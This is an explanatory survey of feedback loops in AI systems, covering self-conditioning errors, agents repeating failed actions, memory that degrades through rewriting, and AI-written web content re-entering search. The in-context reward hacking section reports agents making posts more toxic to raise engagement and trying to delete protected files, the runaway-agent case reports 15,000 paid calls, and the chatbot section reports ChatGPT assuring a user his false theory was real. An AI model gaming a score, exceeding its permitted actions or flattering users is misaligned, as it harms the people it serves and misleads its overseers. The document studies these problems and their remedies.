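Showing the model only its most recent turns improved its accuracy, and shorter histories worked better. In the example above, counting only the last five answers instead of ten halves the gain to 0.45, and the long-run error rate falls from 10 to 1.8 per cent. This works for the running sum because each turn needs only the latest total and the next word. But an agent that needs an instruction from an hour ago would lose it. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, found that dividing a task into isolated steps improved reliability more than shortening the context did.

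Asking the models to check their own work was less successful. Sinha and colleagues told them to verify the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before adding the next number. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better in the early turns, but the checks filled their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on gained almost nothing, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a similar earlier finding that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse.

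The same Qwen3 reasoning models did not need such a check, because their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Developers had trained these models with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer. Asking ordinary models to write out their reasoning did not keep their accuracy stable in this way.

Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be how they avoided the loop. They could do this in the running-sum task because all the words and their numbers remain in the context, so a model can add them up again. An agent often can't start over in this way, because its earlier output may be the only record of what it has done.

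The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed agent runs. They judged that something similar had occurred in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (a set of tasks for general assistants), 33 per cent on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (a set of simulated household tasks). These figures depend on the judgement of the researchers, who did not edit the histories to check whether the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

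### A mistake that persists

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) followed up the experiment with a simpler kind of carried-over value. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off, processed up to 400 records one at a time. Each reply began with a counter that rose by one. In 20 runs, repeated on a second machine, the model never got the counter wrong.

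Serval then added 10 to one counter value in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still 10 too high 20 steps later. When a line before each new record contained the last correct value, the model returned to the right count within two steps, again in all 20 runs.

This differs from self-conditioning because the model kept adding one correctly, so it would have made no new mistakes under Sinha and colleagues' measure. The displacement returned in full each time (a gain of 1), so it stayed the same size.

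The counter was also fragile, going wrong in 15 of 20 runs within 200 steps when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record. When Serval also stated the correct value just before every record, the counter never went wrong. Neutral text of the same length did not help. A single reminder after the first mistake was unreliable. Of 15 runs in which the counter failed, five never recovered, and four recovered for at least five steps but later went wrong again.

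The reminders came from the experimenter's software, which always had the correct number. They show that the model will use a correct value if given one, but they don't show that it could find one itself. An operator would need a trustworthy external record to provide such reminders.

Serval's results also suggest that errors in the history are not the only cause of decline. The model got worse at recognising records it had seen before after step 200, even in runs with no earlier mistakes. This is weak evidence, because the comparison includes only five late errors on each machine. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from a related hypothesis, that a model's own earlier output can reduce its accuracy even when that output is irrelevant to the current problem.

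### Reasoning models that read a wrong draft

Reasoning solved the problem in the running-sum task, but it does not solve it in every task. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems with one or two incorrect draft solutions, and told the models to check each draft before writing a new solution.

The table averages the results over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

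| Model | Correct with no draft | Correct with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

The two strongest models in the table, both released in 2025, lost only 2 or 3 points. Differences that small may not mean much because each set contained only 10 to 21 problems, although the researchers sampled 16 answers to each. The smaller open models' losses were too large and too consistent across tasks to be explained by the small number of problems.

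Most of the drafts came from other models, so this part of the study measures how a model reacts to a wrong solution in its context, not a full feedback loop. In a further test of the full loop, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous answer, and its accuracy gradually fell. When the same model instead wrote several independent solutions and took a majority vote, accuracy rose with the number of solutions.

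Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, to study how drafts influenced the models' new solutions. Each solution is a sequence of arithmetic operations, so the researchers could count the changes needed to turn one into another. Solutions written after reading a wrong draft resembled that draft more closely than solutions written without it. The models reused some of the draft's steps but did not copy it outright.

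Telling the models plainly that the draft was wrong did not prevent the loss of accuracy. When they correctly rejected the draft themselves, two Nemotron models recovered most or all of their normal accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its own. Because these cases were a selected group, the comparison only suggests that a model can correctly identify a mistake and still be influenced by it.

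The running-sum and draft experiments probably had different results because the reasoning models in the first ignored their old answers, while those in the second had instructions to study theirs. An agent that revises its own code or plan is closer to the second case.

### Agents that repeat a failed action

When an agent's action fails, its software normally adds the action and the error message to the context, then asks the model to continue. The error message should act as stabilising feedback by making the same action less likely. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that it made the action more likely in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

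Gumaan fixed four possible actions at each decision point and compared the probabilities the model gave them before and after the failure appeared in its context. The probability of repeating the failed action rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it reproduced the failed call exactly in 19 per cent of cases, compared with none before the failure.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not say whether the action had worked. Most of the increase remained, because 83 per cent of it came from the presence of the action's text, regardless of what the message said. In a program-repair task, a real error message pushed the models slightly away from the faulty code, but the tendency to copy was much stronger.

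Telling the model not to repeat the call did not help. Replacing the exact text of the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76 per cent of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt was the worst remedy. It multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because it returned the model to the context that had produced the failure. Short histories did help in the running-sum task, but there each turn brought a new word, so the context was never the same twice.

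These models are tiny by current standards, and the result may not hold for the much larger models in commercial agents. Agents can also get stuck for a simpler reason, which is that their software retries without limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a search of the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops with no effective stopping rule. In one example, a program keeps requesting a plan from a model until it can parse the answer, with no cap on attempts, time or tokens. The search found such problems in 47 projects, or 0.7 per cent, and the main risk was a large bill. A code scan can show that an endless loop is possible, but it can't show whether one has happened.

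*AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes a runaway agent at a financial services company. The company had given the agent the job of resolving discrepancies in its accounts. When a tool failed on a corrupted empty value, the agent kept trying to correct the record. It made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) is a news report on the case, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), from a firm that runs agents itself, gives a fuller account.

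That is more than four calls a second, at around $3.30 each. At that speed, a daily spending report would arrive long after the money had gone. Churchill recommends a spending limit that the software checks before each call, stopping the agent when the limit is reached. It is unclear from the account whether the agent's record of failed attempts made it more likely to try again, as in Gumaan's experiment, or whether its software kept restarting it, but a spending limit would work in either case.

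### Revising work to raise a score

An agent can also read back its own output together with a score, then revise the output to raise that score. Qualities the score doesn't measure may get worse. In 2024, Pan and colleagues called this *in-context reward hacking*. Reward hacking normally means that a model learns in training to score well without doing what its developers wanted. In-context reward hacking comes from repeated revision, without any change to the model's weights.

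*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tested four models that each wrote social media posts and revised them over several rounds to attract more engagement. It measured how often the posts tended to become more toxic during a run.

| Model | Released | Runs in which toxicity rose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2024 | 85% |

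Wan and colleagues summarise these results as 50 to 80 per cent, although the Llama figure is higher. If toxicity changed at random, it would rise in about half of the runs, so the baseline for comparison is 50 per cent. The GPT-3.5 figure is barely above that, though a test that also accounted for the strength of each trend found a significant increase. The results for the other three models are clearer, but the test statistics imply that the Llama figure comes from only about 20 runs.

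The study also gave agents tasks with simulated tools, where the feedback was the result of each action instead of an engagement score. Unprotected models behaved unsafely in 22 to 33 per cent of these runs. In an example from Pan and colleagues' earlier work, an agent that had to delete files also tried to delete protected ones to complete more of the task.

The paper proposes a defence in which the model lists safety rules before it starts, then generates several versions of each output and picks one based on both safety and performance. With this defence, toxicity rose in 37 per cent of GPT-4's runs, compared with 76 per cent without it, and engagement scores still improved.

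GPT-3.5 estimated the engagement, so the results depend on one model's predictions of what people like and may not carry over to a live platform. All four models are also at least two years old, and newer ones may refuse to write toxic posts or find subtler ways to raise the score. The study also didn't test models that wrote each post without seeing their earlier versions. That comparison would show how much of the rise came from reading back their own posts and how much from the instruction to seek engagement.

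### Models in conversation with each other

When two models talk, each responds to replies that its own earlier outputs influenced. If both are copies of the same model, they have the same tendencies, so neither is likely to correct the conversation when it drifts.

In tests reported in *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let pairs of Claude Opus 4 instances talk freely with no task. Nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness and the models' own existence. Many then moved on to mutual gratitude and spiritual language, and some ended in strings of emoji or near-silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points.

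The same state appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of test conversations that began with a specific, sometimes harmful, task or role. That conversations with such different beginnings reached the same state suggests it is something like a stable equilibrium.

When two instances of a model drift towards warm, philosophical replies in conversation with each other, the drift alone does not show how strong the feedback loop is. A model with a slight preference for such replies would drift that way if each reply built on the last. But it might also write them in any long conversation without a purpose, whatever its partner said. Editing the middle of the conversation, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running sum, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the two instances returned to the same theme after an abrupt change of subject, that would be evidence of a stable state.

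Other research suggests that models besides Claude also drift. Sinha and colleagues cite work in which larger models' personalities changed more over long conversations. They suggest that self-conditioning is similar, in that the model drifts towards a personality that makes mistakes.

### People and chatbots

A person in the loop can correct a chatbot, but the chatbot can also influence the person. The clearest experimental evidence of mutual influence comes from a simpler kind of AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, people judged whether groups of faces were more sad or more happy on average. They chose "more sad" slightly too often, in about 53 per cent of cases. A neural network trained on their answers chose it in about 65 per cent.

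New participants then did the same task and saw the network's answers. They became more likely to choose "more sad" themselves, and the shift was larger than when participants saw other people's answers. An accurate AI, by contrast, improved people's judgements.

These experiments show both halves of a loop, from people to AI and from AI to people. Glickman and Sharot did not train a new network on the second group's answers and repeat this for many rounds, so the results do not show where the bias would settle. The network's short judgements about pictures are also very different from weeks of conversation.

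A conversation with a chatbot can become a feedback loop within minutes. A user suggests an idea, the chatbot agrees and elaborates, and the user replies with a bolder version, stated more confidently. The chatbot's next reply then builds on a transcript in which both sides have already accepted the idea. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could reinforce delusions, because chatbots tend to agree with users and adapt to what they write, while some mental illnesses make people less able to revise a false belief. The paper proposes this mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs.

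The best-documented cases come from journalists who obtained full transcripts. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Hill and Freedman, 2025) describes a Canadian man who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He asked many times whether the ideas were real, and the chatbot assured him they were. He began to doubt them when he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

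The journalists also had Gemini and Claude continue the original conversation from various points, and both responded much as ChatGPT had. Gemini's responses were sceptical when it was given a fresh description of the theory, but not when it was given the accumulated transcript. This comparison is informal and concerns a single case, and the two tests may have used different versions of Gemini. Still, it suggests that the transcript itself sustained the delusion, whichever model continued it. It also suggests checking such a claim by putting it to a model in a new conversation that contains none of the earlier agreement.

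Individual cases cannot show how often chatbots cause or worsen delusions. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. The estimate does not measure how often ChatGPT caused or worsened these symptoms, because some of these people would have been ill without it, and people may talk to chatbots more as they become ill.

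## What happens when an agent's memory is written from its own past work?

External memory extends an agent's feedback loop from one task to the next without changing the model's weights. The agent retrieves records of similar tasks, acts with those records in its context, and stores what it did and how it turned out. In many systems, a language model also summarises the records into general lessons, which the agent retrieves in later tasks.

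A raw record lists what happened, such as that an agent opened two drawers, took an egg and heated it in the microwave. A lesson is an inference from such records, such as "check the drawers before using the microwave". Lessons are shorter than records and apply to more tasks, but a lesson can be wrong even when every record behind it is accurate.

### Agents copy what they retrieve

Raw records can also spread errors. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested one agent that answers questions about hospital records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on a network. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output, even when the stored output was wrong.

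Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples. The table shows its success rate under four rules for adding its own work.

| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

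To measure the effect of stored errors, the researchers ran the driving agent again with the same retrieved examples but replaced its stored outputs with correct ones. The corrected version did better immediately. When the agent stored everything, or everything the language model approved, the gap between the two versions grew as the agent completed more tasks. With the strictest storage rule, the gap disappeared.

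The loop can amplify good work as well as bad, depending on what enters the memory. But the strictest rule for choosing what to store requires the correct answer to every task, which a deployed agent rarely has.

### How a deleted lesson can return

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a less direct route, which it calls *error reproduction*. Suppose the lesson about drawers is wrong because the drawers never matter. An agent that follows it wastes a few steps but often completes the task anyway. Its record then shows that it opened drawers and then succeeded. A model that summarises several such records may conclude that opening drawers is part of the method and write the same lesson again, even if it never sees the original.

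Deleting the original lesson does not change those records or any lessons the model has already derived from them. To remove the error, a developer would have to find and correct these too.

The paper divides the risk into three probabilities. The first, q, is the chance that the records behind a new lesson include work done with a faulty lesson in context. The second, α, is the chance that the new lesson is then faulty, and the third, η, is the chance that the system stores it. The chance that all three happen is q × α × η. If the values were 40, 50 and 50 per cent, that chance would be 10 per cent.

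This formula covers one act of summarising, so it does not show whether faulty lessons multiply. That depends on the loop's gain, which is the average number of new faulty lessons that each stored faulty lesson causes. Wang and colleagues did not measure it.

#### Ten rounds of learning from experience

The researchers tested agents on household tasks (ALFWorld), shopping tasks (WebShop) and simulated school science tasks (ScienceWorld). They used three models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. They ran the whole experiment three times.

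The proposed method, Anti-Persistence, stores raw records and outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, it retrieves similar records and either uses them directly or has the model turn them into temporary guidance. This guidance can describe actions to imitate, a plan or mistakes to avoid. The method chooses between these options mainly by how well each has worked on similar tasks, and discards the guidance when the task ends.

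The table shows success rates after the tenth round. ExpeL is an earlier method that stores lessons.

| Memory | ALFWorld, Llama | ALFWorld, Qwen | ALFWorld, Gemma | Average over all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 70.4% | 72.7% | 40.6% |
| ExpeL | 7.2% | 88.0% | 96.7% | 45.0% |
| Lessons only | 42.7% | 84.7% | 92.7% | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 33.3% | 81.9% | 95.3% | 49.3% |
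| Records only | 41.6% | 84.4% | 96.0% | 53.5% |
| Anti-Persistence | 54.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 59.9% |

With Llama, ExpeL reduced success on ALFWorld from 29.3 to 7.2 per cent, while Anti-Persistence raised it to 54.7 per cent. With the other two models, the seven memory methods tested beat the agent without memory in 40 of 42 comparisons, so the paper's title overstates the danger of memory in general. However, the results suggest that storing lessons with the records can be worse than storing records alone, since it lowered average success from 53.5 to 49.3 per cent.

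A more direct test of storage compared two versions of the proposed method. Both wrote guidance for the current task, but one discarded it afterwards and the other kept it for later tasks. Discarding the guidance worked better in all four settings tested. The difference was large for Llama on ALFWorld (54.7 against 26.7 per cent) and small for Qwen (96.0 against 92.7 per cent).

Anti-Persistence's overall lead may depend on careful tuning. One setting controls how quickly the method discounts older results when choosing a type of guidance. With Qwen on WebShop, the default value of 0.998 gave 54.0 per cent success. The three other values tested gave 44.7 to 48.7 per cent, all below the 50.7 per cent from raw records alone.

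#### Do errors really regenerate?

Stored guidance could do harm simply because agents reuse it, even if no error appears in a newly written lesson. The evidence that errors pass from old lessons to new ones is correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if agents' success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings examined, lessons were more likely to be flagged if they came from work done with a flagged lesson in context. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

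Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern. If agents retrieve certain lessons mainly for hard tasks, those lessons will look harmful, and so will new lessons from the same tasks. The flags also depend only on success rates, so they do not show that an old lesson and a new one contain the same mistake. The paper acknowledges that the association does not establish cause, and it does not report how many lessons were in each group.

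In a separate test, the researchers gave Qwen either correct or deliberately wrong lessons for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. Success was 23 per cent without lessons, 40 per cent with correct ones and 20 per cent with wrong ones. The drop from 23 to 20 per cent is about one task, so the wrong lessons did little immediate harm. The test did not continue into later rounds, where the agent would reproduce errors. A stronger test would plant a wrong lesson, let the agent work with it, delete it, and then compare how often the lesson returned with how often it arose in an agent that had never seen it.

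### Drift through repeated rewriting

Many systems also rewrite their stored text as new information arrives. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give an example of how this can harden a preference:

- The user says, "I like mild spicy food."
- The first rewrite says that the user likes spicy food.
- A later rewrite says that the user loves very spicy food.
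- The agent suggests ghost pepper wings.

Each version of the memory is close to the one before it, but if the model sees only the latest version, it cannot restore the word "mild" once a rewrite has dropped it. If the user then accepts the wings, the order could enter the memory as further evidence that they like very hot food.

The example is an illustration, but Liu and Zhao (2026) measured a similar kind of hardening in *Memory Is a Derivation* by tracking whether memories correctly described events as planned, uncertain or real. When a Gemma model wrote the memories, the error rate rose from 15.8 per cent at first extraction to 78.1 per cent by the fourth round. With a Qwen model, it rose from 12.0 to 92.6 per cent. In one case, a woman was described in the conversation as aspiring to set up a sports academy, but the memory recorded that she was actively building one.

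These figures do not isolate the effect of rewriting, because the set of memories and the writing settings also changed between rounds.

Rewriting can also lose facts. In a small experiment in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters read a document containing 12 facts and periodically replaced its notes with a summary. It later recalled 33 to 56 per cent of the facts. When it searched an archive of the original text instead, it recalled about 95 per cent.

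More definite wording is sometimes justified. *rEDMRec* (2026) describes a recommender whose written notes about users and items became more specific and less hedged during training in three of four categories. One note that began "Very limited data" became a firm statement of taste. The paper counts this change as an improvement, and it may be one if the system had learned more about the user. But the paper's score rewards specific wording and penalises hedging, so a higher score could reflect either better knowledge or overconfidence.

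#### Testing what the rewriting does

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether the rewriting itself makes an agent worse. They chose 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles into its memory. Its accuracy on the puzzles fell to 53 per cent by the tenth round when it updated the memory after each puzzle, but stayed at 100 per cent when it wrote the memory from all the solutions at once. The solutions were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

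A further experiment compared several ways of updating the memory, using a longer series of puzzles.

| How GPT-5.4 could update its memory | Success after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Add, rewrite and delete lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

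Two versions only added lessons, and they differed in whether the model could read its earlier lessons while writing new ones. Hiding them raised success from 50 to 70 per cent. This is stronger evidence of a feedback loop than the association in Wang and colleagues' study, because here the researchers cut the loop and measured the change. Forbidding rewriting while still allowing deletion helped by about the same amount, 20.8 points. The remaining gap between 70.0 and 76.6 per cent can be explained without a loop, because even a first summary leaves out some useful detail.

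Stronger models declined too. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control over their own memories, including the freedom to revise or delete anything. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without memory, peaked at 80 and ended at 68 after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58, then fell to 48, still above its starting score. GLM 5.2 returned to its starting score, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below its own. Some of the fall from each peak may be due to chance, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be partly luck.

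*Hippo* (2026) reports the opposite problem. In its experiments, agents that kept accumulating experience without consolidating it lost their early gains and could end up worse than agents with no memory. The agents stored reflections on past attempts, which are already inferences, so the result does not contradict the good results for raw records. But it suggests that forbidding rewriting is not enough when faulty lessons can pile up.

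### Stored preferences that change tool settings

A memory can be accurate and still influence tasks where it does not apply. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built 105 scenarios in which an agent had to use a tool for professional work while its memory held unrelated personal preferences. In one, the memory included the user's liking for skimming novels, and the agent chose "quick" validation instead of "comprehensive" before merging a large product catalogue.

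The degradation rate is the share of important settings that changed to a worse value than the model had chosen without memories. In tests of eight models, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with memories of such preferences and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral personal memories, so simply having memories explains only a small part of the effect.

These are worst-case figures, because the researchers revised each scenario over up to four attempts to produce the largest effect on GPT-5.2. The rates do not measure how often the problem occurs in normal use. Some of the effect came from words that the memories shared with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped in memories from other scenarios with no shared words, 85 per cent of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 per cent for GPT-5.4.

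Real tools have similar weak points. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 publicly listed tools as vulnerable. The researchers copied the definitions of 50 flagged tools into a test environment and produced the effect in 42, compared with three of 50 unflagged tools. In one example, an agent made a private software project public, exposing code subject to health privacy rules.

In these tests, a stored preference could affect a tool setting but not the reverse, because the agent handled a single request and its choice never entered its memory. A loop would form if the agent recorded that it had used quick validation and a later summary turned this into "the user prefers quick validation". That memory would then make the same choice more likely next time. Dabas and colleagues did not test this, but they did find one step towards it. Three common memory systems often removed the personal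 context when storing a preference and kept it as a general instruction.

### What each remedy cuts

Remedies for faulty memories act at different points in the cycle.

| Remedy | What it cuts | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping source records | each summary's dependence on the last | records of actions that a faulty lesson influenced |
| Expiry or deletion | further use of the removed entry | records and lessons derived from it |
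| Checks before storage | the entry of faulty lessons | faulty lessons that pass the check |
| Discarding guidance after use | direct reuse of lessons | their influence on stored records |

#### Keeping source records

If a system keeps the original conversation, it can restore the word "mild". Lam and colleagues propose regularly correcting the working memory against a log that the agent cannot edit, though they do not test this design. If each rewrite adds at most one unit of error, 100 rewrites could add 100 units. Correcting the memory every ten rewrites would limit this to about ten, plus any error that the correction misses. This calculation assumes that errors simply add up.

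*HabitusMem* (2026) instead stores each belief about a user with its evidence, scope and current status. An agent can then distinguish between a habit confirmed many times and a single remark, and between a preference that has changed and one the user has withdrawn.

Source records do little to prevent error reproduction, because they include the actions that a faulty lesson caused. They also keep growing, so a system eventually needs a way to select from them or compress them.

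#### Expiry and deletion

Removing a harmful memory entry can immediately improve an agent's performance. Zhang and colleagues deleted a stored procedure that had led a WebShop agent to keep clicking to the next page instead of buying the product, and the agent's success rate rose.

It is hard to choose which records to delete. Xiong and colleagues found that deleting rarely retrieved records shrank the memory by 60 to 85 per cent and changed the success rate by less than 2 percentage points. But this rule would keep a faulty record that the agent retrieves every day. The expiry rule that Lam and colleagues discuss has the same weakness, because it measures an entry's age from the last time the agent retrieved it.

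Deleting records that had led to poor results worked well only with a reliable judge. For the network agent, deletion raised the success rate from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent when the researchers judged results against the correct answers, but lowered it from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent when a language model judged them.

Users may also struggle to replace an old preference. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) found that insecure coding preferences stored in ChatGPT and Gemini mostly remained after attempts to update them. But in ChatGPT, an explicit contradiction replaced the old memory every time. In Gemini, the old memory remained, but the code was about as secure as it was without any stored preference.

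#### Checks before storage

Current models are poor at rejecting unsupported memories. In Liu and Zhao's tests, three models accepted between 59 and 90 per cent of them, depending on the model and method. Stricter checking could also make a model reject valid memories. When the researchers asked a Gemma model to confirm four extra details, all of them true, the share of valid memories it accepted fell from 93 to 3 per cent. A system that rejects anything inconsistent with its memory may also miss real changes, such as a user's new address.

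Checking an agent's lessons can still improve its memory. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess each new lesson from a Qwen agent on WebShop, which raised success from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent. But when they added the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer, success fell from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent, so lessons that passed the check were not useful in every task.

Labelling doubtful entries is a weaker form of checking. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied errors in a memory that an agent writes for itself, with no attacker involved. Labels changed the outcome only when they were related to whether an entry was true, and in the paper's own loop they were not.

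#### Discarding guidance and filtering memories

Anti-Persistence stops one task's guidance from passing directly to the next, but the guidance still affects what the agent does, and the agent stores a record of that. The method also prevents the agent from reusing reliable lessons. Writing guidance for each task did not increase the average number of model calls, which was about 9.3 per task, compared with 9.5 for raw records alone.

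None of this stops an agent from applying an accurate preference to the wrong task, because the problem is how the agent uses the memory. Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories, which lowered its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 for neutral memories. A separate filter removed every misleading memory from their scenarios, where personal and professional matters were easy to separate. In 50 harder cases, it kept only 61 per cent of the relevant memories and let through 10 per cent of the irrelevant ones. For example, a memory that a user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics is relevant to planning meals, because it suggests that the user is vegetarian.

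## What happens when search returns text that AI systems wrote?

The web can act as an external memory that AI systems share and anyone can write to. A chatbot with a search tool fetches pages and answers from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Suppose a chatbot reads ten pages about running shoes and recommends five pairs. A shop expands the answer into an article and publishes it, and a search engine indexes it. The next time someone asks about running shoes, the chatbot may read that article and repeat the recommendations, even though its weights have not changed.

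Researchers have observed the first three steps of this loop on the live web, but have only simulated the last two.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People publish AI-written text | live web |
| Search engines return it | live web |
| AI systems cite it | live web |
| A system cites a page based on its own earlier answer | simulation only |
| Its later answers change as a result | simulation only |

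### How much of the web is AI-written

Recent estimates of the AI-written share of the web run from a tenth to a half, largely because the studies count different things. Four studies sampled Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers also use as training data. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counted pages that AI had written or substantially edited. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (Graphite, a marketing agency, 2026) counted newly published articles. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) counted websites whose text is mostly machine-written.

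| Study | What it counted | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | the same, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Graphite | new English articles, early 2026 | 50% |
| He and colleagues | English websites first archived in early 2026 | 21% |

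Old pages lower the AI-written share of the web as a whole. This also helps to explain why Graphite found no growth in the share of new articles since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 before. If half of new articles are AI-written, the overall share keeps rising towards a half as they accumulate. But that alone would not make it rise faster, and the two studies may differ because Graphite counts only articles.

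The gap between 10 and 33 per cent for English pages is harder to explain, because both studies used the same archive and main detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues corrected for AI-written pages that the detector misses, which they put at about 28 per cent of fully AI-written English text. The same correction would raise Pew's figure only to about 14 per cent. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters. In their study, the detector flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022, when almost none can have been AI-written, compared with about 1 per cent in Pew's early samples. These differences may not account for the whole gap.

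Pew's 35 per cent is also limited because only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random sample, according to the Pew Research Center's notes on its method. Pew also reports that a second detector agreed with the first on 96 per cent of pages, but chance alone would produce agreement on about 90 per cent because most pages are human-written.

Detectors do worst on text that differs from what their makers tested. Open Pangram detected 36 per cent of AI-written text in languages other than English, and wrongly flagged 28.5 per cent of older bilingual pages before Visokay and colleagues corrected for this. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. The detectors missed at most 1 per cent of passages that models wrote from a simple prompt, but 10 to 18 per cent of passages in which models imitated a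 particular author.

Some free detectors also miss text from newer models. He and colleagues used one called Binoculars, which identified nearly all the test sites they made in 2025 with Wix, a website builder. It identified none of the 67 more they made in September 2026, although Pangram's commercial detector caught them all. They therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds. Their data show a dip in AI-written sites in late 2025, which may reflect the detector's failures rather than a change in the web.

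### What search engines and chatbots return

He and colleagues also entered the titles of 10,000 how-to articles into Bing in 2025. Of the 18,169 sites in the results that they could classify, 13.6 per cent were mostly machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 44 per cent of the queries. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the others, with a median rank of 12 compared with 11.

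Chatbots cite these pages too. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions from real people about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through Pangram. All four systems cited AI-written pages, which made up about 16 per cent of the sources. The share was highest for questions about the environment.

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) counted a higher share of pages as AI-written, at 38.9 per cent of those ChatGPT cited in January 2026 and 42.7 per cent in June. Most of their questions asked for comparisons that marketers often target, such as the best restaurants in a city. For their other questions, the shares were 20.6 and 27.5 per cent. They also used a different detector and included pages that it judged to be partly AI-written.

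Druck and Smith work at Graphite, the agency that estimated that half of new articles are AI-written. In that earlier piece, Graphite said that such articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the newer count. Neither audit shows how often a system cites a page based on one of its own answers.

### Do rankers favour machine-written text?

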